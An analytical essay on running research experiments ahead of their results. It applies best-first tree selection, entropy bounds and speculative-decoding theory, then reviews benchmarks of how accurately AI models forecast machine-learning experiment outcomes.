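The best-first rule picks the *P* likeliest experiments, which gives the largest possible sum of *P* probabilities. The only other requirement is that the list include the experiments leading up to each one chosen, since a version of Experiment 3 is no use without the matching version of Experiment 2. The rule meets this requirement because an experiment can't be likelier than the one before it, as the project needs one more result to reach it. The *P* likeliest experiments therefore form a connected tree, as long as the laboratory breaks ties by taking the earlier experiment.

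The earlier formulas are special cases of this sum. In a full tree, the probabilities of the versions of each step add up to 1, so the sum over *d* levels is *d* completed steps. On a single path, the probabilities are 1, *p*, *p*² and so on.

Tunstall used this rule to compress data in 1967, before it was used in processors. His method cuts a string of symbols into pieces of varying length and replaces each piece with a code of fixed length, so longer pieces give better compression. Baer (2008), in *Efficient Implementation of the Generalized Tunstall Code Generation Algorithm*, explains that extending a piece raises the average length by the probability of that piece, so the best choice is always to extend the most likely one. In his example, 70 percent of the symbols are of one kind and the method may use four pieces. Their average length is 2.19 symbols, which matches the figure for the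 three experiments above because the calculation is the same.

### Six paths on a processor

Uht proposed the rule for processors in 1992 and called it disjoint eager execution. "Eager" means that the processor may follow both sides of a branch, and "disjoint" means that it starts on them at different times. In 1995, Uht and Sindagi reported that the rule yielded more parallelism than either branch prediction or following both sides at once, given the same hardware.

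Readers often missed the second part, so Uht later published a short note to correct them. At a branch, the processor continues down the predicted side, and it comes back for the other side only when that side has become likelier than anything further along the predicted path. In the note, Uht answers "No, no, no and furthermore no" to the idea that the processor goes down both sides as soon as it reaches a branch.

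The example in *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* has room for six stretches of code between branches and a predictor that is right 70 percent of the time.

| Strategy | Chance of needing each of the six stretches | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24, 0.17, 0.12 | 2.06 |
| Both sides of every branch | 0.70, 0.30, 0.49, 0.21, 0.21, 0.09 | 2.00 |
| Disjoint eager execution | 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.30, 0.24, 0.21 | 2.28 |

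The last strategy replaces the two least likely stretches of code on the single path with two likelier ones on side branches. The sums exclude the code before the first branch, which the processor is certain to need. In a laboratory, the equivalent of that code is Experiment 1, so the laboratory would run seven experiments and complete 3.06, 3.00 or 3.28 steps on average, depending on the strategy.

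Uht's note also says that going ever deeper on one path wastes resources even at accuracies above 90 percent, which is true only once the path is long enough. The first side experiment has probability 1 − p, so it should wait until the next experiment on the main path is less likely than that. This happens after four experiments at 70 percent accuracy, nine at 82 percent, 22 at 90 percent, 59 at 95 percent, and 459 at 99 percent. A laboratory with fewer machines than the number for its accuracy should run only the experiments on the main path.

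The simulations fit this pattern. With a predictor that was right 90.5 percent of the time, disjoint eager execution was identical to single-path speculation on machines with 8 or 16 paths, and performed better only at 32. A typical tree for 90 percent accuracy has 34 paths, with 24 on the main line and ten in four short side chains near the start.

Disjoint eager execution added little by itself. *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* reports a speed-up of 8.5 over running one instruction at a time, compared with 7.6 for following both sides. The speed-up reached 31.9, with 100 paths, when the processor could also run instructions that don't depend on a branch without waiting for it. In a research project, those instructions would correspond to experiments with a branching factor of 1, which are worth looking for before speculating on anything.

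A processor's branches resolve at different times. Each time one resolves, the processor discards the wrong side and uses the freed hardware to run the next most likely stretch of code. A laboratory whose experiments vary in length could do the same, re-ranking the remaining experiments whenever a machine comes free.

### Fifteen experiments at 82 percent accuracy

Suppose the laboratory has 15 machines and correctly forecasts the next experiment 82 percent of the time, a figure from tests of how well AI models forecast experimental results. Each experiment has two branches.

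| Method | How it uses 15 experiments | Steps per round |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | every version of four steps | 4.0 |
| Single path | one chain of 15 | 5.3 |
| Best-first | a chain of 11, plus 4 at the side | 5.5 |

The single-path figure comes from the formula for a chain of guesses. Engineers use the same formula for language models that predict several words ahead, as in *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026).

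The four side experiments are the other version of Experiment 2, two versions of Experiment 3 that would each be needed if exactly one forecast were wrong, and one such version of Experiment 4. They replace the last four experiments in the chain of 15, each of which had only a 6 to 11 percent chance of being needed.

In a very long project, 15 machines would cut 100 days of one-at-a-time work to 25 with the full tree, 19 with the single path and 18 with best-first. Most of the further saving beyond the full tree comes from using forecasts at all, and the choice between the single path and best-first hardly matters at this size. But the single path is already close to its cap of 5.6 steps per round, while best-first keeps improving with more machines and completes 6.9 steps per round with 30.

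### How much each doubling of compute buys

How fast best-first improves depends on how uncertain the results are. The uncertainty of a result with two branches, its *entropy*, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. A coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A result that the laboratory can forecast with 82 percent accuracy has 0.68 bits, and one it can forecast with 99 percent accuracy has 0.08.

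A round with *P* experiments can end in *P* + 1 ways, because each experiment added to the tree replaces one possible ending with two. A round with 15 experiments has 16 possible endings. When the round is over, the laboratory knows which one happened.

Each step the project completes settles *H* bits of uncertainty on average, so a round that completes an average of *E* steps settles an average of *E* × *H* bits. This needs a proof because the number of steps varies with the results. *Rooted Trees with Probabilities Revisited* (Böcherer, 2013) restates the general theorem behind it.

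Finding out which of P + 1 endings happened can't settle more than log₂(P + 1) bits, and settles that much only if the endings were all equally likely. So E × H is at most log₂(P + 1), which means

steps per round ≤ log₂(P + 1) / H

No way of choosing the experiments can exceed this limit. With 15 experiments and 82 percent accuracy, the limit is 4 / 0.68 = 5.9 steps, and best-first completes 5.5.

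Best-first stays close to the ceiling because it always splits the most likely ending in two, which keeps the endings roughly equal in probability. *Bounds on the Entropy of a Function of a Random Variable* (2017) gives a guarantee for Tunstall's method that also applies to best-first. The uncertainty about the ending falls short of log₂(P + 1) by less than log₂(1 / (1 − p)) bits, regardless of the number of machines. At 82 percent accuracy, that limit is 2.5 bits.

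*Renewal theory in analysis of tries and strings* (2009) gives the remaining gap for large trees. Steps per round approach log₂(P + 1) / H plus a constant, which is about −0.3 at 82 percent accuracy and −0.9 at 90 percent. For a few special values of p, including 0.5, a small oscillation replaces part of the constant. Doubling P adds 1 to the logarithm, so each doubling of compute adds 1/H steps per round.

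| Next-step accuracy | Entropy *H* in bits | Steps gained per doubling | Best-first steps with 1,000 experiments | Single-path cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 14 | 5.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 33 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 12 | 103 | 100 |

These figures are calculations that nobody has checked by measurement in a laboratory. They assume that every step has two branches and that all forecasts are equally reliable. For the two highest accuracies, the 1,000-experiment figures come from adding up the likeliest experiments directly, because at those levels the formula is accurate only for larger trees. For the same reason, going from 1,000 to 2,000 experiments at 99 percent accuracy adds only about 6.5 steps, and the gain reaches the full 12 steps per doubling only in larger trees.

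Best-first is the same as the full tree at 50 percent accuracy and nearly the same as the single path at 99 percent. It helps most at accuracies in between. At 82 percent, it completes 14 steps, while the full tree completes 10 and the single path fewer than 6.

Adding machines is a poor substitute for improving forecasts. At 82 percent accuracy, the laboratory would need to run more than 600,000 experiments at once to get from 14 steps per round to 28. If it raised its accuracy to about 94 percent, it would reach 28 steps with the original 1,000 experiments.

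### A budget for surprise

A result with probability *q* carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise. At 82 percent accuracy, a result that matches the forecast carries 0.29 bits, and one that contradicts it carries 2.47. Adding the surprise along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so choosing experiments best-first means running every experiment whose path has a total surprise within some limit.

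With 15 experiments, the budget is about 3 bits. Ten correct forecasts in a row use 2.9 bits, so the main chain can be 11 experiments long. One wrong forecast uses 2.5 bits, which leaves room for only one or two correct ones. A branch with two wrong forecasts would use 4.9 bits, so the round can't include it.

With 1,000 experiments, the budget is nearly 9 bits of surprise, enough for about 30 correct forecasts in a row, or for three wrong ones and a few correct ones. On average, a round of P experiments can cover roughly log₂(P) bits before the laboratory has to stop and wait for results. The more accurate the forecasts, the more steps those bits cover.

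The law can also be read as a smaller branching factor, because each further step under best-first multiplies the total by about 2^H instead of *b*. The value of 2^H is 1.6 at 82 percent accuracy, 1.2 at 95 percent and 1.06 at 99 percent. The total still grows exponentially, however good the forecasts are.

Exponential growth can be compatible with Uht's note, in which the hardware for disjoint eager execution grows only with the square of the depth. A tree grows with the square of its depth if each of its side chains contains a single wrong forecast. At 90 percent accuracy, best-first builds only this kind of tree for its first 300 or so experiments. It then starts to cover paths with two wrong forecasts, then three, and the growth becomes exponential.

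The same law holds with more than two branches, but *H* is then the entropy of the distribution over all possible results. Suppose the likeliest of three next experiments has an 82 percent chance and the other two have 9 percent each. The entropy rises to 0.86 bits, and each doubling of the number of experiments adds 1.2 steps instead of 1.5. The drop is larger when every result is covered, because each further step then takes about three times as many experiments, and a doubling adds only 0.6 steps instead of 1.

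### The limit on guessing a language model's next words

The same problem arises in generating text with a language model. The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than producing one token. The draft can be a tree, with several possible continuations at each point.

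Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, prove a limit on how much time this can save. They assume that drafting takes no time and that checking takes the same time for any draft of up to *P* tokens. They also assume that the drafting method is deterministic and has access to the large model's exact probabilities. To make the proof manageable, they treat the uncertainty at each position as an independent draw from the same distribution, though they call this assumption unreasonable for language, where some passages are much more predictable than others.

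Their first step is the best-first rule, with the same proof as above, and it doesn't depend on the last assumption. The best draft tree consists of the *P* token sequences that the large model is most likely to produce. Then they show that the expected number of tokens per pass is at most

(μ + μ₂) / μ² × ln P + a constant

where μ is the average entropy of the next token and μ₂ is the average of the squared surprise. (They use natural logarithms, so their entropies are in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) This bound holds for trees of limited size, but it is looser than the 1/H law. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, they measured averages of 0.683 for μ and 2.960 for μ₂. Those values make the factor in front of the logarithm 7.8, more than five times the 1.5 that the 1/H law would give.

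For very large *P*, however, they prove that the best achievable number of tokens per pass is about ln P / μ, which is the 1/H law again. So the law still holds when some steps are harder to predict than others, as long as *H* is the average entropy.

A laboratory can run experiments further ahead if it knows which of its forecasts to trust. If half its forecasts are 99 percent reliable and half are 65 percent reliable, the average accuracy is 82 percent whether or not it knows which are which, but knowing lowers the average entropy from 0.68 bits to 0.51. Each doubling of the number of experiments then adds about 2 steps instead of 1.5.

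In Pankratov and Alistarh's measurements, entropy varied with both the model and the task. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.153 nats on the same five kinds of task, less than a quarter of the smaller model's average. By the 1/H law, doubling the draft would gain about 4.5 tokens per pass with the larger model and 1.0 with the smaller one. The smaller model averaged 0.279 nats when writing code and 1.088 in conversation.

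Pankratov and Alistarh then tested the theory on EAGLE-3, a leading drafting system. Across several models with about 8 billion parameters, and with drafts of 60 tokens, the number of tokens accepted per pass rose almost linearly with the number the theory predicted. On Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE-3 fell short of the theoretical limit by about a factor of two, which they attribute to errors in the drafts. This factor is rough because their plotted limit omits a correction that may be sizeable for drafts this short.

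They also analysed a drafter with imperfect knowledge, which is closer to a laboratory's situation. If the drafter ranks sequences by its own probabilities, the cross-entropy replaces the entropy. The cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who believes the drafter's probabilities, and it is larger than the true entropy whenever those probabilities are wrong.

Overconfidence can therefore slow a laboratory down. Suppose its forecasts are right 82 percent of the time but it treats them as 99 percent reliable. It builds a main chain of nearly 500 experiments, most of which it will almost never reach, and covers at most one wrong forecast. With 1,000 experiments, it completes about 11 steps per round instead of 14. As it adds machines, each doubling eventually adds only about 0.8 steps, less than if it had ignored its forecasts and covered every result. To use best-first well, a laboratory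 needs to know how often its forecasts are right.

### Accepting and rejecting in parallel

Statisticians have tried all three strategies on Metropolis–Hastings, a sampling method that accepts or rejects each proposed step. They call running ahead *prefetching*. *Accelerating MCMC via Parallel Predictive Prefetching* (Angelino, Kohler and colleagues, 2014) reviews the earlier attempts. Using *J* processor cores to cover every branch speeds up the sampler by a factor of about log₂ J, so 64 cores make it at most six times faster.

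A second approach is to assume every proposal will be rejected. Samplers often work best when they accept about 23 percent of proposals, so this assumption is right about 77 percent of the time. The speed-up can't exceed 1/0.23, or about 4.3, however many cores there are. With 64 cores, this approach is slower than covering every branch without predicting which is likeliest.

A third approach, which Strid published in 2010, assigns each core to the step most likely to be useful, as best-first does. With 64 cores and a fixed acceptance rate of 23 percent, the formula above gives a speed-up of about 7.5, if communication between cores takes no time.

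Jiang and colleagues recently compared two of these strategies directly in a test on language models. They first had PreSTO cover the accept-or-reject tree level by level. On one set of coding problems, raising the number of proposals per round from 8 to 20 raised the steps per round from 3.59 to 4.91. That is 1.3 more steps for 1.3 doublings, which matches the full-tree formula, although this may be partly luck because a rejection in PreSTO doesn't need a new proposal.

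They then had PreSTO predict each decision and choose the proposals that would complete the most steps on average. With 20 proposals, this raised the steps per round from 4.91 to 6.54 and made the sampler 1.37 times faster, bringing it to nearly twice the speed of one-at-a-time sampling. Prediction helped because most decisions were nearly certain. Across seven sets of problems, between 67 and 95 percent of the branches had a probability within one percentage point of 0 or 100 percent. The level-by-level search had been using many of its proposals on branches that the sampler almost never took.

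Angelino and colleagues went further by updating their predictions while the work was in progress. In their problems, deciding whether to accept a proposal meant checking it against a million or more data points. Each worker split this check into 100 batches and sent back estimates as it went. A central program used the estimates to recalculate which steps the sampler was likely to need. It moved workers off steps that had become unlikely, and if one became likely again, a worker resumed it where the last worker had stopped.

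A laboratory could treat half-finished training runs the same way, stopping those that now look useless and giving their machines to other runs. But it would have to be careful, because the error curves of different optimizers can cross late in training.

With 64 workers, their sampler finished its first 9,575 steps 16.8 times faster than with one worker, taking 16 minutes instead of more than four and a half hours. For a short time it ran more than 40 times faster. But over the whole run of 50,000 steps the speed-up was only 5.8, and their timings imply a speed-up of about 5 for the steps after the first 9,575. That is slightly less than the theoretical speed-up from covering every branch.

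The predictions had become harder. Early on, the sampler was far from the answer, and most proposals were either much better or much worse than its current state, so a small part of the data was enough to tell which. Later, the proposals were about as good as the current state, and the estimates often stayed uncertain until the workers had checked almost all the data.

Research results may well become harder to forecast as a project goes on. The first changes to a poor training recipe tend to make large differences, which are easier to forecast. Once the recipe is good, the remaining changes make small differences in either direction, and forecasts of them may be little better than chance. A laboratory that measured its forecasting accuracy early in a project would overestimate the later benefit of starting experiments before earlier results arrive.

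## Measuring how well AI models forecast experimental results

How far a laboratory can usefully run ahead depends on *p*, the chance that a forecast names the right next experiment. The 82 percent in the earlier examples is a real measurement of a slightly different quantity. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well AI models forecast machine-learning experiments. None of these tests measured *p* directly, so a laboratory would need to convert their results before using them.

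### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025; not the Wen who compared optimizers) compiles 1,585 pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The forecaster reads both descriptions and predicts which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. At least one idea in each pair appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

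OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on about 52 percent of the pairs, and more advanced models of the time, such as o3, did little better. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up related papers, its accuracy rose to 77 percent. The scoring was a little strict, because the test presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. Guessing at random each time would have scored only 25 percent.

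Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs on language processing to 25 researchers, with five judging each pair. The majority view was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). With so few pairs, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Picking the best researcher on each topic after the fact gives only 60 percent. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas, the system scored 63.6 percent. This is probably a better guide than 77 percent to how it would do on a laboratory's own ideas, which haven't been selected for publication either.

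Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested how well AI models predict which of two whole programs will score higher. AI agents had written the 895 programs for 26 past contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. For each pair, the forecaster read both programs and a report on the data. Over 18,438 pairs, the best forecaster, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for always picking the more complicated program.

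Even running two programs doesn't always show which is better. Competitors test their programs on validation data, which is set aside for that purpose, but the contest is judged on hidden data. The program with the better validation score also won on the hidden data in only 72.2 percent of pairs. A laboratory still needs to forecast its own validation score, because it uses that score to choose its next experiment, even though the score may be a poor guide to which program is really better.

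Zheng and colleagues then built the forecaster into an agent, ForeAgent. It drafts ten changes to its current program, compares them in pairs without running them, and runs only the one it predicts will do best. On five tasks, it reached its peak performance in about a sixth of the time taken by a similar agent without forecasts. ForeAgent still waits for each result before planning the next step, but a laboratory could use forecasts both to skip weak candidates and to start the next experiment before the last one finishes.

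### Predicting what a change will do

In the optimizer example, the laboratory has to forecast whether one change to its recipe will help or hurt. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of forecast on eight Kaggle contests. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to working programs and carried them out. Five models then read each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Dropping failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes to analyse.

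The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction in 82 percent of cases, and the other four models ranged from 69 to 78 percent. The models were worse at predicting the size of an effect. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so its predictions and the real changes shared about half their variation. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranked highest would deliver about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea available. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2 standard deviations.

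Forecast accuracy varied widely between tasks. The R² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on spotting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. In one of the dog-breed experiments, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a model simple, and expected this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score rose by a standard deviation.

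GPT-6 Astra was trying to lower the score because Bansal and colleagues had told the models to do so with half of their ideas, while keeping the ideas plausible, to get a range of outcomes. This makes the 82 percent hard to apply to real research, where nobody proposes changes to make things worse. The success rates they give for each model's ideas imply that about 43 percent of all the changes raised the score, so always guessing "worse" would have been right about 57 percent of the time. Guessing that each idea had its intended effect would have been right about 74 percent of the time, although the forecasters didn't know which effect was intended.

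Of the ideas meant to raise the score, 88 percent of those from Claude Fable 5.1 did, compared with 62 percent from GPT-6 Astra and 52 percent from the open-weight model Kimi K3. A laboratory that took its ideas from Fable 5.1 could therefore have exceeded 82 percent accuracy on these tasks by always predicting success. However, the starting programs were only average for their contests, and success would surely be rarer on a well-tuned recipe.

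AI models forecast experiments much better when they can read past results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100s, a widely used data-centre GPU. In five of the settings, Claude Opus 5 predicted the gains from experiments it had not seen. Wang and colleagues scored its forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the experiments in the right order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the actual one. The average score was 0.51 when the model had no records and 0.77 when it could read earlier results from the same setting.

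Raising the model's reasoning effort helped much less than adding records. In one setting, going from the lowest effort to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Across 13 models, the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them. Records from other settings also helped, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in five settings that involved pretraining.

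Records of other experiments can mislead a forecaster that ignores differences between settings. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve the model in one setting, Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped in other settings. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse, by almost exactly as much as Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

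Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the exact validation scores of experiments from *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight research problems on which a model designs experiments and a separate agent carries them out. They used 1,173 experiments that humans and models had proposed for four of the problems. For each prediction, the forecasting model saw the earlier experiments from the same project and their scores.

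Jaffe and Sherburn measured forecast errors in units of the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.61, and predicting that it will equal the best score so far gives 0.56. Training involves randomness, so no forecaster can reach zero error. They ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this randomness alone causes an error of at least 0.21. Current models have an error near 0.41, about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21.

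If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by October 2030, with a range from late 2029 to the end of 2031. Jaffe and Sherburn forced the curve to end at 0.21, so this date assumes that forecasts will eventually get that good and estimates only when. Skill at choosing experiments seems to be improving much faster. TasteVal's main measure compares the compute a model needs with what a human expert needs to reach the same score. On this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025.

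A forecaster can also wait until the experiment has started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed models the first 20 percent of each of 682 training runs and asked them to predict the rest. In one set of runs, a change to the code took effect only after the first 20 percent, so the early error curves did not reflect it. Two models used a description of the change to order all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20 percent mark was right for 46 percent of the pairs. For a two-day experiment, 20 percent is less than ten hours, so a laboratory could keep some of its machines in reserve until then and still avoid most of the wait.

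### Forecasting a pass or a fail

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is the closest existing test to what a laboratory needs. Six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model that proposed it set a threshold in advance, such as an improvement of five percentage points, and gave the probability that the result would pass it. Other agents then ran nearly all the experiments, including the ones the proposer ranked last, and about 37 percent passed.

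Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The models scored 0.192, about the same as a forecaster that always claims to be 74 percent sure and is right 74 percent of the time (0.74 × 0.26). Using the pass rate from the other papers as the forecast scored 0.240. Averaging the forecasts of six models that had read only the paper and the written plans did slightly better than the models' 0.192, at 0.179.

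Designing an experiment didn't seem to help a model predict its result. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the plans, did about as well as the one that had searched the literature and proposed the experiments. A laboratory can therefore have a second copy make the forecasts with little compute while the main agent keeps working.

### From a test score to next-step accuracy

With only two possible next experiments, most of these figures convert to a value of *p*. Pairwise accuracy and direction accuracy carry over unchanged. A rank correlation *r* needs a formula. If predicted and actual gains both follow bell curves, the share of pairs that the forecasts put in the right order is

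1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πr/6)) / π

which gives 68 percent for a correlation of 0.51 and 79 percent for 0.77.

| Test | Reported figure | As *p* | Single-path cap | Steps gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 61.5% of pairs | 0.62 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, no records | correlation 0.51 | 0.68 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Kanke | Brier score 0.192 | 0.74 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 77% of pairs | 0.77 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
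| Wang and colleagues, with records | correlation 0.77 | 0.79 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Bansal and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | 82% of directions | 0.82 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

TasteVal's result doesn't fit in the table because an error of 0.41 is consistent with almost any accuracy, depending on how close the forecasts are to the point where the decision changes. Suppose the laboratory keeps a change if it raises the score, and forecast errors follow a bell curve. When the model predicts a rise as large as the typical change, the score goes up about 97 percent of the time. When it predicts a rise one-tenth as large, the score goes up only 58 percent of the time.

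Taken literally, the table implies that a laboratory following a single predicted path could complete at most three to six steps per round. The actual limit could be higher or lower, for several reasons.

The right next experiment may be one of many. When Zheng and colleagues asked a model to pick the best of several programs, its accuracy fell from 61 percent with two programs to 43 percent with three and 31 percent with five. Random guessing among five would be right 20 percent of the time, so the model had some skill, but too little to help much with running ahead. If the favourite has a 31 percent chance and the other four share the rest equally, each doubling of compute adds 0.44 steps, compared with 0.43 from ignoring the forecasts and covering all five. A laboratory that tests six widths at once and tunes the winner can expect its forecasts to be about this weak, unless it has good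 records.

The next experiment often depends only loosely on the last result, so a forecast can get the score wrong and still lead to the right next experiment. *ASAP* (Guo, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a system that tunes a model's settings over a series of training runs. During each run, the system predicts the score and plans the next run as if the prediction were true. If the real score is close enough, it keeps the plan. The predictions came from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and were typically off by 5 to 8 percent. Yet in most rounds the system chose the same settings as it would have with the true score.

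ASAP plans just one step ahead, so it never bases one prediction on another. The tests in the table also cover only single steps. Wang and colleagues measured every change in a setting against the same starting recipe, and Bansal and colleagues always gave the forecaster the real score of the current program. They leave sequences of ideas to future work. A laboratory that starts four steps at once has to forecast Experiment 3 before it has seen the results of Experiments 1 and 2. It can assume that Muon won, since that version of Experiment 3 matters only if Muon did, but it doesn't know by how much or whether training was stable.

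Nobody has measured how much this reduces accuracy. If accuracy fell by two percentage points with each step, from 82 percent to 80, 78 and so on, a chain of 15 experiments would complete about 4.3 steps per round instead of 5.3. That is still slightly more than the 4 steps the same machines would complete by covering every possible result.

Forecast errors may also be correlated. A model that misunderstands how Muon interacts with the learning rate will probably get several results wrong for the same reason. Correlation makes it more likely that all the forecasts on the main chain are right. If two forecasts are each right 82 percent of the time, both are right 67 percent of the time when their errors are unrelated, and 82 percent of the time when they always fail together. The laboratory can also make new forecasts after the first surprise, so one misunderstanding may waste only one round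 of experiments. But correlation makes experiments on side branches less likely to be useful, because they need one forecast to be wrong and the next ones to be right. A laboratory that treats errors as unrelated will run too many of these experiments.

Zhao and colleagues found that no method reliably predicted which training runs would fail. The model in *MLE-World* (2026), which is trained to predict what happens when a machine-learning program runs, does worst on programs that run out of time. The tests in the table mostly leave out such failures, although they count against *p* in a real project. Bansal and colleagues dropped failed runs from their analysis, and Zheng and colleagues compared only programs that had produced valid results.

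The 82 percent figure is therefore reasonable to use in calculations, but it does not measure how well a laboratory could run experiments ahead of their results. The real figure could well be higher for simple decisions to keep or drop a change, when there are good records of similar experiments, and is probably much lower for choices among many candidates.

### What a direct test would record

A direct test would follow a chain of real experiments. Before each result arrived, the forecaster would list the possible next experiments and give each one a probability, leaving some probability for anything not on the list. It would do the same for two, three and four steps ahead, assuming particular results for the steps in between. The test would then record which experiment the project ran next, and what a simple rule such as "the change fails" would have predicted.

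*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) already uses a similar method with agents that fix software. Before each action, the agent writes down whether it expects the next check to pass and whether it trusts that forecast. Running the code then shows whether the forecast was right. Training on these outcomes raised forecast accuracy from 44 to 69 percent. Software checks take far less time than training runs, but forecasts would be recorded in the same way.

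Whoever chooses the next experiment should not know which follow-ups are already running. Otherwise they might choose one of those to save time, and the forecasts would look more accurate than they are.

The most useful score would be the cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal, in bits, of the experiment the project actually ran next, given the probability the model assigned to it. Each doubling of compute eventually adds a number of steps equal to 1 divided by this score. The score works for any number of branches and, unlike next-step accuracy, penalises overconfidence.

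A test with 200 forecasts would measure an accuracy of 82 percent to within about 5 points. Karpathy's agent runs about ten experiments an hour, so it could produce 200 results in 20 hours, while a chain of two-day experiments would take more than a year. The findings might not hold for larger experiments, but they would at least show how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead.

### Knowing which forecasts to trust

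A forecaster is *calibrated* if the results it rates 90 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a forecaster that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which predictions are more likely to be right.

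Suppose two laboratories both forecast correctly 82 percent of the time. Laboratory A states 82 percent confidence for every step. Laboratory B states 99 percent for half the steps and 65 percent for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. By the entropy law, each doubling of compute lets A run about 1.5 steps further ahead of its results, and B about 2.

With 1,000 experiments at once, B completes about 18 steps per round and A about 14. With 15 machines, B's advantage is small. If reliable and unreliable steps alternate, A completes about 5.5 steps and B between 5.6 and 6.4, depending on which kind of step comes first.

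The benefit depends on B's labels being right. If B assigned the same two labels at random, its forecasts would be 82 percent accurate under either label, and each doubling would add only 1.0 step, the same as ignoring the forecasts and covering both results every time. B would then do better to state 82 percent for every forecast, as A does. If B had the labels exactly backwards, each doubling would add less than 0.7 of a step.

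The evidence is mixed on whether models' confidence in their forecasts matches their accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that their model was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. In Kanke's test, four of the six models overestimated how often their experiments would pass, and the other two underestimated it. The worst result comes from the natural sciences, where *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models correctly predicted 14 to 26 percent of experimental outcomes and were severely miscalibrated. Human experts were about as accurate, at roughly 20 percent, but they were much better at judging which questions they could answer. They were right on 80 percent of the questions they considered most predictable and 5 percent of those they considered least predictable.

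A laboratory can sort forecasts by the kind of experiment instead of relying on the model's assessment of itself. Zhao and colleagues scored forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than repeating the last value. The best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth error curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, and 0.43 on the noisier curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.31 on runs that hobbyists and others had shared online, which had few measurements. The ASAP system learns a separate error tolerance for each task as it runs, and it ended up accepting errors of 3 percent on the most predictable task and 25 percent on the least predictable.

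The laboratory has to check its confidence labels against results, which takes time. A single chain produces roughly 180 results a year. If half of the forecasts for these are labelled 99 percent, about one of those 90 should be wrong if the label is accurate, and four or five if the true accuracy is 95 percent. A year is therefore long enough to tell 99 percent accuracy from 95 percent, but not from 98 percent.

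### Why run an experiment with a predictable result?

Jaffe and Sherburn argue that forecasting matters because a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it, and can save the compute for uncertain ones. *Bayesian experimental design* formalizes this argument. Researchers using it choose the experiments they expect to provide the most information, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) explains, and a nearly certain result provides almost none.

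A laboratory should skip an experiment if the chance of a wrong forecast, multiplied by the compute that acting on it would waste, is less than the compute needed to run the experiment. For example, if a forecast is 99 percent reliable and a mistake would waste ten times the experiment's compute, skipping the experiment wastes, on average, a tenth of the compute that running it would use.

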